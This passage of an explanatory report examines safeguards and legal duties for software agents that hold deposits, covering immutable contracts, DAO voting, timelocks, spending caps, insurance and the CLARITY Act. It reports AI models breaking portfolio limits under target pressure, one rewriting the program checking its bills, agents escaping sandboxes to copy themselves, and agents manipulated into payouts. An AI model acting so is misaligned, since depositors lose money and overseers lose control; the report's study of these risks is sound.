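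The idea is close to execution autonomy, but it focuses on the systems an agent depends on. Hu and Rong offer no way to measure hardness, and a long list of layers can make an agent look harder to stop than it is. An agent that needs a server, a model and a blockchain fails if any one of them fails, but an agent that can use any of ten hosts loses hosting only if all ten refuse it. The number of layers therefore matters less than whether the agent can replace what it loses at each layer.

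Hu and Rong argue that responsibility diffuses through the layers until it "systematically evaporates". A cable company does not inspect the data it carries, and the people who run a blockchain will process any valid transaction. The owner of a TEE machine cannot see what it is computing, and its manufacturer cannot access it remotely. The agent makes the decisions, but no court can fine or imprison it. Each supplier can reasonably say that the harm arose elsewhere.

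This describes the suppliers well but gives too little attention to the people who launched the agent. Someone wrote the program, chose its goal, gave it money and decided to give up the power to stop it. They are still responsible for that decision, especially if they could foresee the harm. Someone may also control the list of approved versions or share in the profits.

Qu and colleagues describe three financial arrangements between a developer and an agent's copies. Each copy can keep its own money, all the copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can pay the developer a tax on its surplus. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason to choose them. Under either of these, investigators could trace the money to a person. The claim that nobody is responsible is closest to the truth if an anonymous developer releases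 an agent, keeps no control and takes no income.

### What depositors would gain

Removing the operator would have prevented some of the losses described earlier. At Drift Protocol, the thief took over an administrator role by deceiving or compromising two council members. Their approvals would have been useless to the thief if no such role had existed. If its maintainer's account is right, AIXBT's attacker broke into a staff dashboard, which would not have existed without an operator. Depositors could also trust a promise about fees, because no operator could break it.

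But the protection covers only what insiders can do to the agent. Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens by mistake, and Bankr's software acted on a sentence that a stranger had induced Grok to write. A sealed key would not have prevented either payment, because nobody stole a key. Hu and Rong describe the Freysa AI experiment, in which people could win a prize only by persuading an agent to pay it out. An agent that holds deposits and reads messages from strangers is in much the same position, but the money it could be persuaded to pay out belongs to its depositors.

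### What happens when something goes wrong

Marino and Juels imagine an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Switching off the agent does not remove the contract, which can go on attracting victims. If the agent acted under a pseudonym, investigators might not find it, and it might start more schemes. It could also offer strangers an automatic reward for committing crimes, and they would not need to trust it or know that it was software.

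Marino and Juels present this as a new kind of harm, but acknowledge several limits to it. Exchanges can check the identity of customers who swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, token issuers can freeze funds, some contracts have a built-in way to stop them, and Ethereum has reversed the effects of a theft. "Unstoppable" is therefore too strong for many agents. Even so, these powers help only if someone uses them in time, which Circle did not do after the theft from Drift Protocol.

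Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape the restricted environment it runs in and copy itself. Such an agent could cause harm without a malicious purpose. Its reward might poorly reflect what its designer wanted, and because money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, it might seek both at other people's expense. Allen and colleagues regard how to detect and stop such an agent on a network where no single party can intervene as an open research question.

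Having to cover its own costs makes an agent more dangerous. Qu and colleagues warn that it may find fraud or spam more profitable than honest work and gradually move towards it. In the experiments with simulated portfolios, most models broke a limit when no permitted trade could meet their return target. A self-funding agent is in a similar position whenever its honest income falls below its costs, and it has no operator who could lower its target or lend it money. Qu and colleagues expect better-trained models to reduce this risk but not remove it.

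Ordinary faults would also be harder to deal with. Compound needed about a week to correct its faulty rewards, but an agent that nobody could repair would keep making the same mistake until its money ran out. Cutting off its server or model might stop the payments, but the key would remain sealed in the TEE, so nobody could use it to return the deposits. Depositors could still recover their money if it sat in a smart contract that let them withdraw without the agent's approval. The designer would have to write this withdrawal right into the contract before launch, because nobody could add it later.

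## Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

Most software that holds other people's money has an operator who can change it. Designers can limit the operator's power, and they can also limit what the agent may do with the money, no matter who controls the agent. Most of the evidence on how well these limits work comes from smart contracts, not language-model agents.

### How many contracts someone can alter

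Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, analysed more than 44 million Ethereum contracts. About 3% (roughly 1.3 million) had a way to replace their code, and developers had used it in 0.34% of those (about 4,500).

A later study, *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), found many more upgrades. It identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, of which 83,085 (10%) had been upgraded. The rate is higher partly because the study started from contracts that had already run code from more than one address, which excludes many untouched contracts. It also included contracts outside the standard proxy designs, which only 30% of the upgraded contracts followed.

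In both counts, an abandoned test contract carries the same weight as a lending pool holding billions of dollars, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that 97% of deposits are safe from upgrades. The counts also leave out contracts whose code is fixed but whose parameters can be changed, although a parameter change was enough to cause the Aave liquidations.

Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents connected with upgrades, involving more than $400 million. In 14, someone installed malicious code, usually after stealing a private key. Most of the other 23 look like mistakes. In August 2024, for example, the developers of the Ronin bridge upgraded it without setting a new variable, which stayed at zero and let attackers get past a security check. About $12 million was involved. Tighter control over who may upgrade a contract won't prevent a mistake like this unless an approver also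 tests the code.

### Votes that one holder can decide

In many projects, token holders formally have the power to make changes. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs on Ethereum, chosen in May 2024 for the size of their treasuries. Half vote on the blockchain, and anyone can then execute a proposal that has passed. The other half vote for free on an outside website, and in almost all of these a multisig then carries out the decision. The multisig's members can ignore the vote, so they hold much of the real authority.

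Pahari and colleagues studied 48 DAOs, 24 of which vote on the blockchain. Nine of those 24 have no delay between a successful vote and its effect, and the rest wait between one and three days. In 15 of the 48, the study found that nobody could block a malicious proposal once it had passed.

Voting power is also concentrated. Token holders can lend their votes to a delegate. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 52 DAOs, the largest delegate controlled a median of 42% of delegated votes and the ten largest together controlled 98%. In about two-thirds of the DAOs with a measurable minimum turnout, the largest delegate could meet it alone. A thief who stole one delegate's key might therefore need few other votes, though this is not evidence that delegates abuse their position.

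An attacker can also buy votes. In July 2024, votes from 29 wallets that had accumulated COMP tokens over four months helped pass a proposal in Compound's governance. Two earlier versions had failed, and opponents had largely stopped voting. About 82% of the votes in favour were cast in the last 34 minutes. The proposal received more than 680,000 votes in favour and passed by fewer than 50,000. No one could veto Compound proposals at the time, and Compound later appointed someone with that power.

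Pahari and colleagues reviewed ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, each because a trusted person or group vetoed the proposal or refused to carry it out. The five that succeeded include an attack on Yuan Finance, where someone had a veto but did not use it. Ten cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but they suggest that a veto works if its holder is paying attention. A veto also gives its holder power over everyone else. At Venus, a lending protocol, a majority supported a proposal to take over the treasury, and the vetoer stopped it.

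Changing the voting timetable is a less burdensome safeguard. Three of the 48 DAOs extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum turnout late, and a fourth, Lido, allows only votes against a proposal on the last day. The other 44 have no such protection against a last-minute rush of votes.

### Delays and the people who can cancel

A timelock is usually a contract that holds the administrator role. The approvers submit the exact instruction they want carried out, and the contract records the earliest time it can take effect. Until then, anyone can read the instruction, and a designated canceller can delete it.

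The best evidence for a delay before changes take effect comes from bridges between blockchains. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, catalogued 72 bridge attacks from 2021 to 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. Attackers often gained or changed a special power just before taking the money. In four of the seven cases with known timing, the theft followed within an hour. At DIMO, where one key could replace the bridge's code immediately, it followed in 24 seconds. An alert is of little use at that speed, but a delay would have given someone time to act on it.

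Depositors need to check that nobody can bypass a timelock's delay. Ahmadvand and colleagues found timelocks with a special role that could act immediately, and they score these as having no delay. Depositors also have to trust that someone reads the queue of pending changes. The power to cancel a pending change matters most when depositors can't withdraw in time, for instance because borrowers have most of the pool's money.

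*Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) proposes another way to protect people who cannot leave. Its middle option requires at least five of nine signers and a delay of at least seven days, and each existing deposit keeps the parameters that applied when its owner made it. A thief who took control of the governance could then harm only later depositors. However, a faulty parameter would also stay in force for old deposits, so the designers would have to provide a separate way out. Another option lets signers freeze new deposits while existing owners withdraw.

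### Signers who can fail separately

A multisig protects money only if its signers are unlikely to fail together. If each of five signers independently has a 5% chance a year of having a key stolen, the chance that at least two keys are stolen in a year is about 2.3%, and the chance that at least three are stolen is about 0.12%. Requiring three signatures instead of two therefore cuts the risk to about a twentieth. But if there is also a 2% chance that the same malware infects every signer's device, the risk stays above 2% with either threshold.

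In October 2024, attackers compromised several signers at Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, and used their approvals to install malicious code. Elem and Talmon put the theft at $50 million, and Wang and colleagues at about $58 million. Radiant's council took almost two hours to pause the protocol on three blockchains.

Software that approves transactions also needs independent sources of data. In April 2026, KelpDAO lost $292 million from a bridge between blockchains that accepted a message once a single verifier had approved it. The attacker fed that verifier false data about events on the other blockchain. Auditors had repeatedly checked the bridge's code, which was not at fault. A second verifier would have helped only if it got its data elsewhere, because false data from a shared supplier can reach both verifiers.

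The single-verifier setting was publicly visible on the blockchain before the theft. Ahmadvand and colleagues report that the weakness was also visible beforehand in 21 of the 29 attacks that exploited a bridge's configuration rather than a bug in its code. Their scoring system gives its lowest mark to the weakness behind 28 of the 29 attacks, but they built the system from these same attacks, so this is weak evidence that it would predict new ones.

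Adding signers slows every change, including repairs. It also makes it harder for an outsider to judge whether the signers are independent, since nine addresses may belong to three people.

### Pauses that expire or arrive late

A separate power to pause an agent lets guardians stop it without letting them rewrite it. Elem and Talmon found that someone used an emergency power in 130 of the 601 attacks where one could have helped. In the 52 cases with the best records, they put the containment success rate at 38% for small groups of key holders, 54% for appointed councils and 88% for votes.

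The cases don't show that votes stop thefts best. Only five of the 52 involved a vote, and most of those votes recovered money that someone had already frozen, while key holders had to deal with many thefts still in progress. A power to freeze one account or switch off one function did no worse than a power to halt a whole protocol or network, and was slightly faster. Guardians may therefore not need the broadest power, although this finding also rests on a small sample.

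Some designers make the power to pause a pool expire, which reassures depositors because guardians could abuse that power. The exchange Balancer did this with some of its pools. In November 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw shared by several versions of the pools. Balancer's team paused the newer ones, but the power to pause an older version had expired before the flaw was found, so nobody could stop the losses there.

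Guardians should hold different keys from the people who approve upgrades. If one theft captures both powers, the thief can simply remove the pause.

### Bounds on a change and on the damage

A contract can reject any new parameter outside a fixed range, or any change larger than a fixed step. Depositors then have to trust only whoever can change the range. However, a necessary change may take several steps, and the intermediate steps may be harmful. Aave's price cap is an example, since the contract limited changes to one input but not the other. Limiting the outcome, such as by setting a minimum for the final cap, would have been safer there.

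A rate limit bounds an outcome directly, by capping how much money can leave in a given period. Ahmadvand and colleagues express the maximum loss as

loss ≤ the smaller of V and C₀ + rΔ,

where V is all the money at risk, C₀ is the amount that can leave at once, r is how fast that allowance refills, and Δ is the time until someone stops the withdrawals. With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour, the loss is at most $1.04 million. If the thief can raise the limit, the bound is V again.

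In a model of all 72 attacks, a rate limit and an emergency stop wherever money could leave reduced total losses from $3.52 billion to $123 million. Adding better protection for keys and verifiers reduced them to $33 million. The model puts the loss from the 2022 Ronin theft at $1.04 million, assuming a response within an hour. The real theft went unnoticed for six days, but even with that delay the formula gives a loss of only about $7 million, so most of the reduction comes from the rate limit rather than a fast response.

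These results come from calculations rather than trials. The model assumes that attackers don't adapt to the limit, for example by stealing a little every day. It also leaves out the limit's effect on honest users. At $1 million a day, depositors would need more than nine months to withdraw $292 million, the amount KelpDAO lost. The paper's scoring system gives full marks to a looser limit of 5% of deposits a day, but it would still take about 20 days for everyone to withdraw.

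A daily withdrawal limit can defeat the purpose of a timelock. If depositors learn of a malicious change 48 hours before it takes effect, but only 5% of the funds can be withdrawn each day, about nine-tenths of the money will still be there when it does. A project that wants both safeguards needs a much longer delay or someone it can rely on to cancel malicious changes.

### Trying a change before it counts

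Developers can apply a proposed change to a private copy of the blockchain and see what happens. LlamaRisk argued that this would have exposed Aave's false price. The test takes time but little money, and depositors have to trust the tester to choose the right cases and report a bad result.

The check can also run automatically on every transaction. Elem and Talmon describe the Phylax Credible Layer, in which developers write rules for states that should never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming open to liquidation in a single transaction. The sequencer, the computer that orders transactions, simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule. Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, added the system to its sequencer in January 2026. The lender Euler Finance is among the first users.

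Elem and Talmon say the method produces no false alarms by construction, but this is true only in the sense that it blocks exactly what the rules forbid. A badly written rule can block an honest withdrawal, and the method does nothing about dangers nobody thought of. Users must also trust the sequencer's operator to apply the rules. Early users have written between one and six rules each, and there appears to be no published count of the thefts these rules have prevented.

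### Knowing which version is running

A public record of versions lets depositors compare what they agreed to with what is running now. Every upgrade on a blockchain leaves a trace, but most people rely on block explorers, websites that translate the ledger into readable pages. Wang and colleagues found that the two main explorers failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts (77%) as upgradeable.

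Someone can also deceive an explorer on purpose. One contract in the study stored the address of a harmless-looking program in the standard place, where Etherscan looks, and stored the address of the program it really ran somewhere else. A depositor who checked Etherscan would have read code that the contract did not run.

For software that runs outside the blockchain, *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) proposes a governance contract in which stakeholders vote on each new version. After the vote, a timelock gives users time to prepare before the new version starts. A language-model agent could use the same arrangement, but the record of each version would have to cover the agent's instructions, permissions and exact model as well as its program. Publishing these would also help attackers and competitors. An operator could instead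 publish only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, but this would tell depositors only that something had changed, not what.

### Limits outside the model

Safeguards on the agent itself work even if the people who control it are honest but careless. The usual tool is a smart account, a wallet that is a smart contract and can have conditions for accepting a payment. Alqithami describes how the Ethereum standard ERC-4337 separates ownership of the main key from permission to make a transaction.

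The charity in the earlier example could keep its main keys with the trustees and give the agent a temporary one. The trustees might allow that key to spend $50,000 a week, only at 12 listed addresses, and only until the end of the month. For each payment, the account's code checks the date and the recipient, then checks that

amount already spent this week + new payment ≤ $50,000.

If any check fails, the payment does not happen, whatever the model has read or concluded.

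The period a spending cap covers matters as much as its amount. With only a cap of $10,000 on each payment, an agent that made 100 payments a day could empty the $5 million reserve in five days. With the weekly cap, the same agent would take almost two years. If the agent's permission also expires after four weeks, it can lose at most $200,000 before a trustee has to renew that permission. The cap must also cover all of an operator's agents together, because in the *EAIR* simulation several agents stayed within their own limits but still overspent as a group.

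A list of approved recipients can fail to protect the money if it includes an exchange. The agent can use the charity's dollars to buy a worthless token there, and an attacker who owns most of that token can collect the money without being on the list. Each new supplier also needs a trustee's approval, and busy trustees may start to approve every request.

An expiry date ends an agent's permission even if nobody notices a problem. Barton and colleagues studied a trading agent that kept following a strategy weeks after its owner had deleted it. An expired key would have stopped the agent from trading. However, permission could also run out at a bad moment, such as when the agent needs to repay a loan.

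Experiments support putting these checks outside the model. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, models refused a direct order to exceed a portfolio limit but mostly broke the limit when they could not otherwise meet a target. Code that rejected the trades would have prevented this. However, no published experiment appears to have repeated that test with an enforced limit, and an agent under pressure might look for a way around it. In a simulated hospital, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the program meant to check its bills, so the agent must not be able to edit the check.

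Checks that run on the operator's own server are weaker. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents for blockchains, describes how the ElizaOS framework scores a proposed transaction using the token's past performance and market conditions, and blocks it if the score is too low. This can stop a foolish purchase, but the operator sets the threshold, so an intruder who controls the server can lower it. Someone who manipulates a token's price may also be able to improve its score.

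Alqithami also proposes a "Policy Decision Record", a standard log of each decision to allow or refuse a transaction and the rule behind it. If AIXBT had kept such a log where its operator could not edit it, outsiders could have checked his account of the theft. Alqithami reviewed 317 works and more than 20 systems, but describes the record and a set of tests for comparing agents' safety as future work.

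### Registries and borrowed reputations

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, is meant to help people and agents decide whether to deal with an agent they don't know. It defines three registries. The first gives each agent an identity and a link to a file describing its services. The second collects ratings from clients. The third records the results of independent checks, such as a validator's report that it repeated the agent's work and got the same answer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes such registries, smart wallets and payment receipts as parts of a system that would let people safely delegate more to software.

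The registries hold no deposits and cannot stop a payment. Their value depends on honest raters, but an operator can create many accounts to praise its own agent. Ratings may also predate a rule change. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can edit the file the token points to, so an agent with a year of good ratings may have a new owner, a new model and new instructions. Naming the agent's version in each rating would let clients ignore ratings older than the last change. No published test appears to have measured whether a good rating predicts fewer losses.

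### Escrow, collateral and insurance

All of these safeguards try to prevent a loss or make it smaller. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a way to pay for the losses that remain. Its authors come from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, two universities and two companies with a commercial interest in agents' payments, t54 and Virtuals. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the proposal for Fortune in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

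The proposal builds on systems that only establish what an agent is permitted to do. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for instance, a user can sign a mandate that limits what an agent may buy. The mandate helps prove whether a purchase was authorised, but does not provide for a refund if the purchase goes wrong.

In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2. Both sides sign an agreement on what counts as success, and neither can change it later without the other's consent. A third party or a contract holds the fee in escrow until the job is done. An underwriter, which works like an insurer, charges the user 20 cents and asks the agent's provider to put up $1 as collateral. The agent receives the $10 only after these steps. It later submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator decides whether it did the job. If it did, the provider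 gets the fee and the collateral back. If not, the fee goes back to the user, who can claim the lost money up to the policy's limit.

If the user declines the insurance or the provider refuses to put up collateral, a person must explicitly accept the whole risk before the job can continue.

The underwriter sets its price by

premium = chance of failure × (money at risk − collateral) × (1 + markup).

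For a $1,000 job with a 10% chance of failure, $400 of collateral and a 20% markup, the premium is $72. Few people would pay that for a currency exchange. If the chance of failure is 0.1%, the premium is 72 cents. The scheme therefore depends on knowing how often an agent fails, and that rate can't be calculated from the published incident reports.

Hua and colleagues tested the idea only in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. They did not try to match the other numbers to real markets. With no markup, users insured 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%. With a 100% markup, they insured 13% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. These loss figures exclude premiums, so they overstate the benefit to users.

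The paper also reports that the underwriter became insolvent when it charged no markup. But under the paper's formula, a premium without a markup equals the expected payout, so the small deficit in that run was probably due to chance. The danger of misjudging risk is much clearer. When the simulated underwriter missed every risk, it charged nothing for insurance and ended with a deficit almost 50 times as large.

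The simulation treats each failure as a separate event. Real failures may happen together, because thousands of agents can share one model and a single bad update could produce thousands of claims on the same day. An underwriter would also need to know whether an operator changed the agent after receiving a quote. The evaluator is another weak point, since a receipt proves that a payment happened but not that it was wise. Chandler Fang, the founder of t54, told Lichtenberg that the paper was a "first step" and that detailed risk models would have to follow.

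### The documented cases against the safeguards

The table gives judgements made with hindsight, not findings. Its second column includes safeguards that would have made a loss much smaller without preventing it. It assumes that each safeguard worked as designed and that someone used it, and that any timelock came with someone who had the power to cancel the delayed action. Because the cases are all failures, the table cannot show how often a safeguard deterred an attacker or caught a mistake that nobody reported.

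| Case | Would probably have prevented or greatly reduced the loss | Present and failed | Delayed a repair, or would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma, 2021–23 | Independent review of each change; comparison of live settings with approved ones | Tickets that engineers did not question | None evident |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Automatic limit on the total position; comparison of versions across servers | A $2 million account limit that could not stop orders | A timelock, though Knight's attempted repair made things worse |
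| Aave price cap, 2026 | Simulation; a one-day timelock | A 3% bound on one input, which helped to cause the error | A timelock with no emergency exception |
| Drift Protocol, 2026 | A timelock; strict bounds on new collateral and withdrawals | Two of five signatures | None evident |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | A timelock after the vote; counting only votes held before the proposal | A one-day wait before the decisive vote | None evident |
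| Compound rewards, 2021 | Simulation with a check on total rewards; a pause that covered rewards | A guardian's pause that did not cover rewards | The vote and two-day timelock, which did delay it |
| Radiant Capital, 2024 | A timelock on upgrades | A multisig; a pause that came after almost two hours | None evident |
| DIMO bridge | Independent signers; a timelock | None reported | None evident |
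| KelpDAO bridge, 2026 | Several independent verifiers; a rate limit with an emergency stop | Repeated code audits; a pause that came too late | None evident |
| AIXBT, 2025 | A spending cap or recipient list in the wallet | Access controls on the dashboard, if the maintainer is right | None evident |
| Grok and Bankr, 2026 | A spending cap or recipient list; a test of the rewritten agent | A block on Grok's replies, lost in the rewrite | A timelock on Bankr's code, which would have postponed restoring the block |
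| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | A spending cap enforced by the wallet | None reported | None evident |

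## Legal duties of those who can change the rules

Several of the safeguards in the previous section are compulsory for trading firms. US and EU law require many firms to limit the orders their software can place, and EU law also regulates how they change that software. US lawmakers and courts are still working out who counts as being in control of a blockchain project.

### Brokers, trading firms and advisers

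The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

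These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through a broker cannot raise its own limit. A language-model agent cannot raise its limit either, because whichever broker sends its order to an exchange has to apply the checks. A broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial limits, and it remains responsible for both.

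The rule does not mention testing or approving new code, but the SEC treated Knight Capital's lack of checks on its update as a breach of the general duty to manage risk. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, also places a duty on individuals. Its *Market Access Rule* refers to a requirement that brokers' staff register if they are involved in designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithmic trading strategies.

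That requirement would not normally apply to a modeller at an investment adviser such as Two Sigma. An adviser's models fall under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which makes the adviser a fiduciary. It must serve its clients' interests with reasonable care and not put its own first. A separate SEC rule requires written compliance policies, a yearly review and a chief compliance officer. Neither the Act nor the rule specifically requires a firm to lock a database of parameters. Such broad duties can cover changes that no rule-writer foresaw, but they give a firm less guidance in advance.

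The EU's standard is much more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading. Before a firm releases or substantially updates an algorithm that executes orders, it must test the algorithm away from live trading, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The tests must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders and positions, and monitor its trading for signs of manipulation. Once a year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months.

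A designated person must review any material change to the "production environment" before it is made, and the depth of the review must be proportionate to the change. The regulation defines the production environment to include "dependent databases", so an edit to live parameters like those at Two Sigma would probably need a review if it was material, even though the code stayed the same. A reviewer who approved such edits without questioning them would not meet the requirement for a proportionate review. For each material change to the software, the firm also records what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

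Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and a faulty program can send new orders a moment later. Knight would also have needed to switch off the program, which the regulation covers separately under testing.

### The CLARITY Act's control test

The main US proposal for blockchain projects is the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act). Its supporters on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) say it focuses on "control rather than code".

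The bill has not become law. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to move towards debating it, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. Many Democrats had tied their support to stronger ethics rules on President Trump's cryptocurrency interests, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026). The vote is therefore weak evidence of how much support the control test has. In mid-November Daodu was still asking whether the bill could pass before it lapsed in January, in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026).

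The first of two main tests in the July 2026 version of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* applies to anyone with "unilateral authority" to "control or materially alter the functionality, operation, or rules of consensus" of a blockchain system. Anyone who meets this test would have to notify the SEC and make disclosures before reselling certain tokens.

The second test covers trading protocols. A protocol meets it if a person, or a group acting in concert, can materially alter the protocol or block people from using it, or if the protocol does not run solely on transparent rules in its code. Those in control could then have to follow the registration and record-keeping rules for securities firms, as well as anti-money-laundering rules. This test does not use the word "unilateral", so a group can be in control even if no member can act alone. The Block's *Senate Republicans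 unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026) reports that a September revision added a similar requirement to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets.

The bill defines a "decentralized governance system" as a transparent, rule-based way of reaching decisions in which nobody controls participation. It would not count such a system as a person or group in control, but participants who agree to exercise control together would lose that protection.

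Regulators would have to settle many details, but the second test would probably apply to common arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | Is someone probably in control? |
|---|---|
| One operator holds an upgrade key | Yes |
| Two of five council members can take over every administrator power, as at Drift Protocol | Yes, if the members act in concert |
| Token holders vote, and a contract carries out the result | Not because of the vote alone |
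| Token holders vote, but a multisig can ignore the result | Probably the multisig's members |
| A council can only pause the protocol, under published emergency rules | Not for that reason alone |
| Nobody can change the code or block a user | No |

Concentrated votes complicate the third row. Under the Senate version, the SEC's rules on token sales would consider whether one person or commonly controlled group has more than 49% of the tokens or votes. The House version limited certain holders to less than 20% of the tokens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crypto Legislation*. Madhwal and colleagues found that the largest delegate held a median of 42% of delegated votes. A delegate with 42% of all votes would be under the Senate's figure but could decide most ballots with low turnout.

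A language-model agent that invests pooled deposits would probably not count as a trading protocol. The definition requires predetermined rules that leave no discretion, and users who do not rely on anyone else for custody. The operator's duties would instead come from the ordinary law on advisers and investment pools. Even where the control test applies, it triggers registration and disclosure requirements, not a duty to refund depositors.

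### Ooki DAO and the liability of voters

The bill treats voting very differently from *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. The company bZeroX ran a blockchain protocol for leveraged bets on token prices and held keys that could change the protocol. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal trading and failing to check customers' identities. It treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which is a group of people with a common purpose but no company, and counted the token holders who had voted as its members.

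A federal court in California ruled that the DAO could be sued as an association and allowed the CFTC to deliver the court papers through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and to shut down its website.

The DAO did not contest the case, so the judgment is weaker authority than a ruling after full argument. The judgment was against the association and did not order any named voter to pay. The founders and their company had settled separately with the CFTC for $250,000, and the settlement order held the founders personally liable as members of the DAO.

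Users of the same protocol sued in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* after a thief deceived a developer and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. In March 2023 another federal judge in California let them pursue a negligence claim on the theory that holders with voting rights were partners in a business. The judge decided only that the claim could go ahead, not whether the holders had been careless. The CLARITY Act's protection for governance systems applies to the bill's own tests, so it might not prevent a similar claim under state partnership law.

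CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the decision to bring the Ooki case, objecting that defining members by their votes would discourage people from taking part in governance. Under the CFTC's theory, a token holder who votes for an urgent repair could become liable for the DAO's violations, while one who ignores the vote would not.

### When nobody approved the particular act

An agent can cause a loss by making a payment or trade that no person chose. Singapore's highest court considered such a case in *Quoine v B2C2*. In 2017 the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update related systems, which cut its pricing program off from outside prices. A trading program belonging to B2C2, a firm that traded on the exchange, then sold ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, but in 2020 the court held that it had no right to do so.

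Quoine argued that B2C2 was taking advantage of an obvious mistake. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program did only what he had told it to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, whose designer cannot predict how it will respond to every message.

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*. The word "modified" covers someone who changed an agent's rules without having built or run it. California enacted the law in October 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026.

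Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The person suing must still prove the rest of the case. Defendants can dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can argue that someone else shares the blame.

Suppose the contractor in the charity example deletes the word "safety" from the agent's instructions, and the agent then moves the reserve into a lending protocol that fails. The contractor could not defend the change by saying that the agent chose the protocol. But they could try to show that the agent would have chosen it under the old instructions too, or that the trustees were partly to blame for putting the protocol on the permitted list.

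Foreseeability is probably the hardest issue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that courts may struggle when an AI system behaves in ways its developers could not foresee. AB 316 still lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which could favour operators of the least predictable agents. However, negligence usually depends on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. The designer of an agent with an uncapped wallet can foresee that it might one day pay too much, even if nobody could predict that a request about an uncle's tetanus would trigger the payment.

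Under AB 316, a developer who is sued cannot blame the agent, though the developer can still argue that a supplier was at fault. This also weakens the claim that responsibility disappears among the many suppliers an agent depends on. The law defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, so it may not cover a lending contract with a fixed formula.

Financial regulators have begun to address AI agents in their guidance. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns brokers that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, that their decisions may be hard to trace, and that badly designed rewards could lead them to harm investors. FINRA suggests that firms consider restricting what agents can do, recording their actions and deciding where a person should step in. The report creates no new legal duties, and existing rules for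 brokers still apply.

### Giving up control to avoid the duties

If the law puts duties on whoever can change the rules, builders may make the rules impossible to change. Suppose that registering as the person in control would cost an operator $1 million a year. The operator could avoid that cost by destroying its upgrade key, but its depositors' expected yearly loss would then be $3.6 million higher than with a 24-hour delay on changes, based on the theory section's figures. An operator that had to cover those losses itself would keep the key.

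The Ooki case offers some evidence that builders think this way. According to the CFTC's complaint, a founder told community members that after the transfer, the company could do nothing when regulators asked it to comply, because it would have given everything to the community. The plan failed, perhaps because the founders had moved the power to a group of voters instead of destroying it.

Destroying the power to change the rules has worked better in at least one case. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no authority to sanction the unchangeable contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. The sanctions law covers property, and the court reasoned that the contracts could not be owned because nobody could control them.

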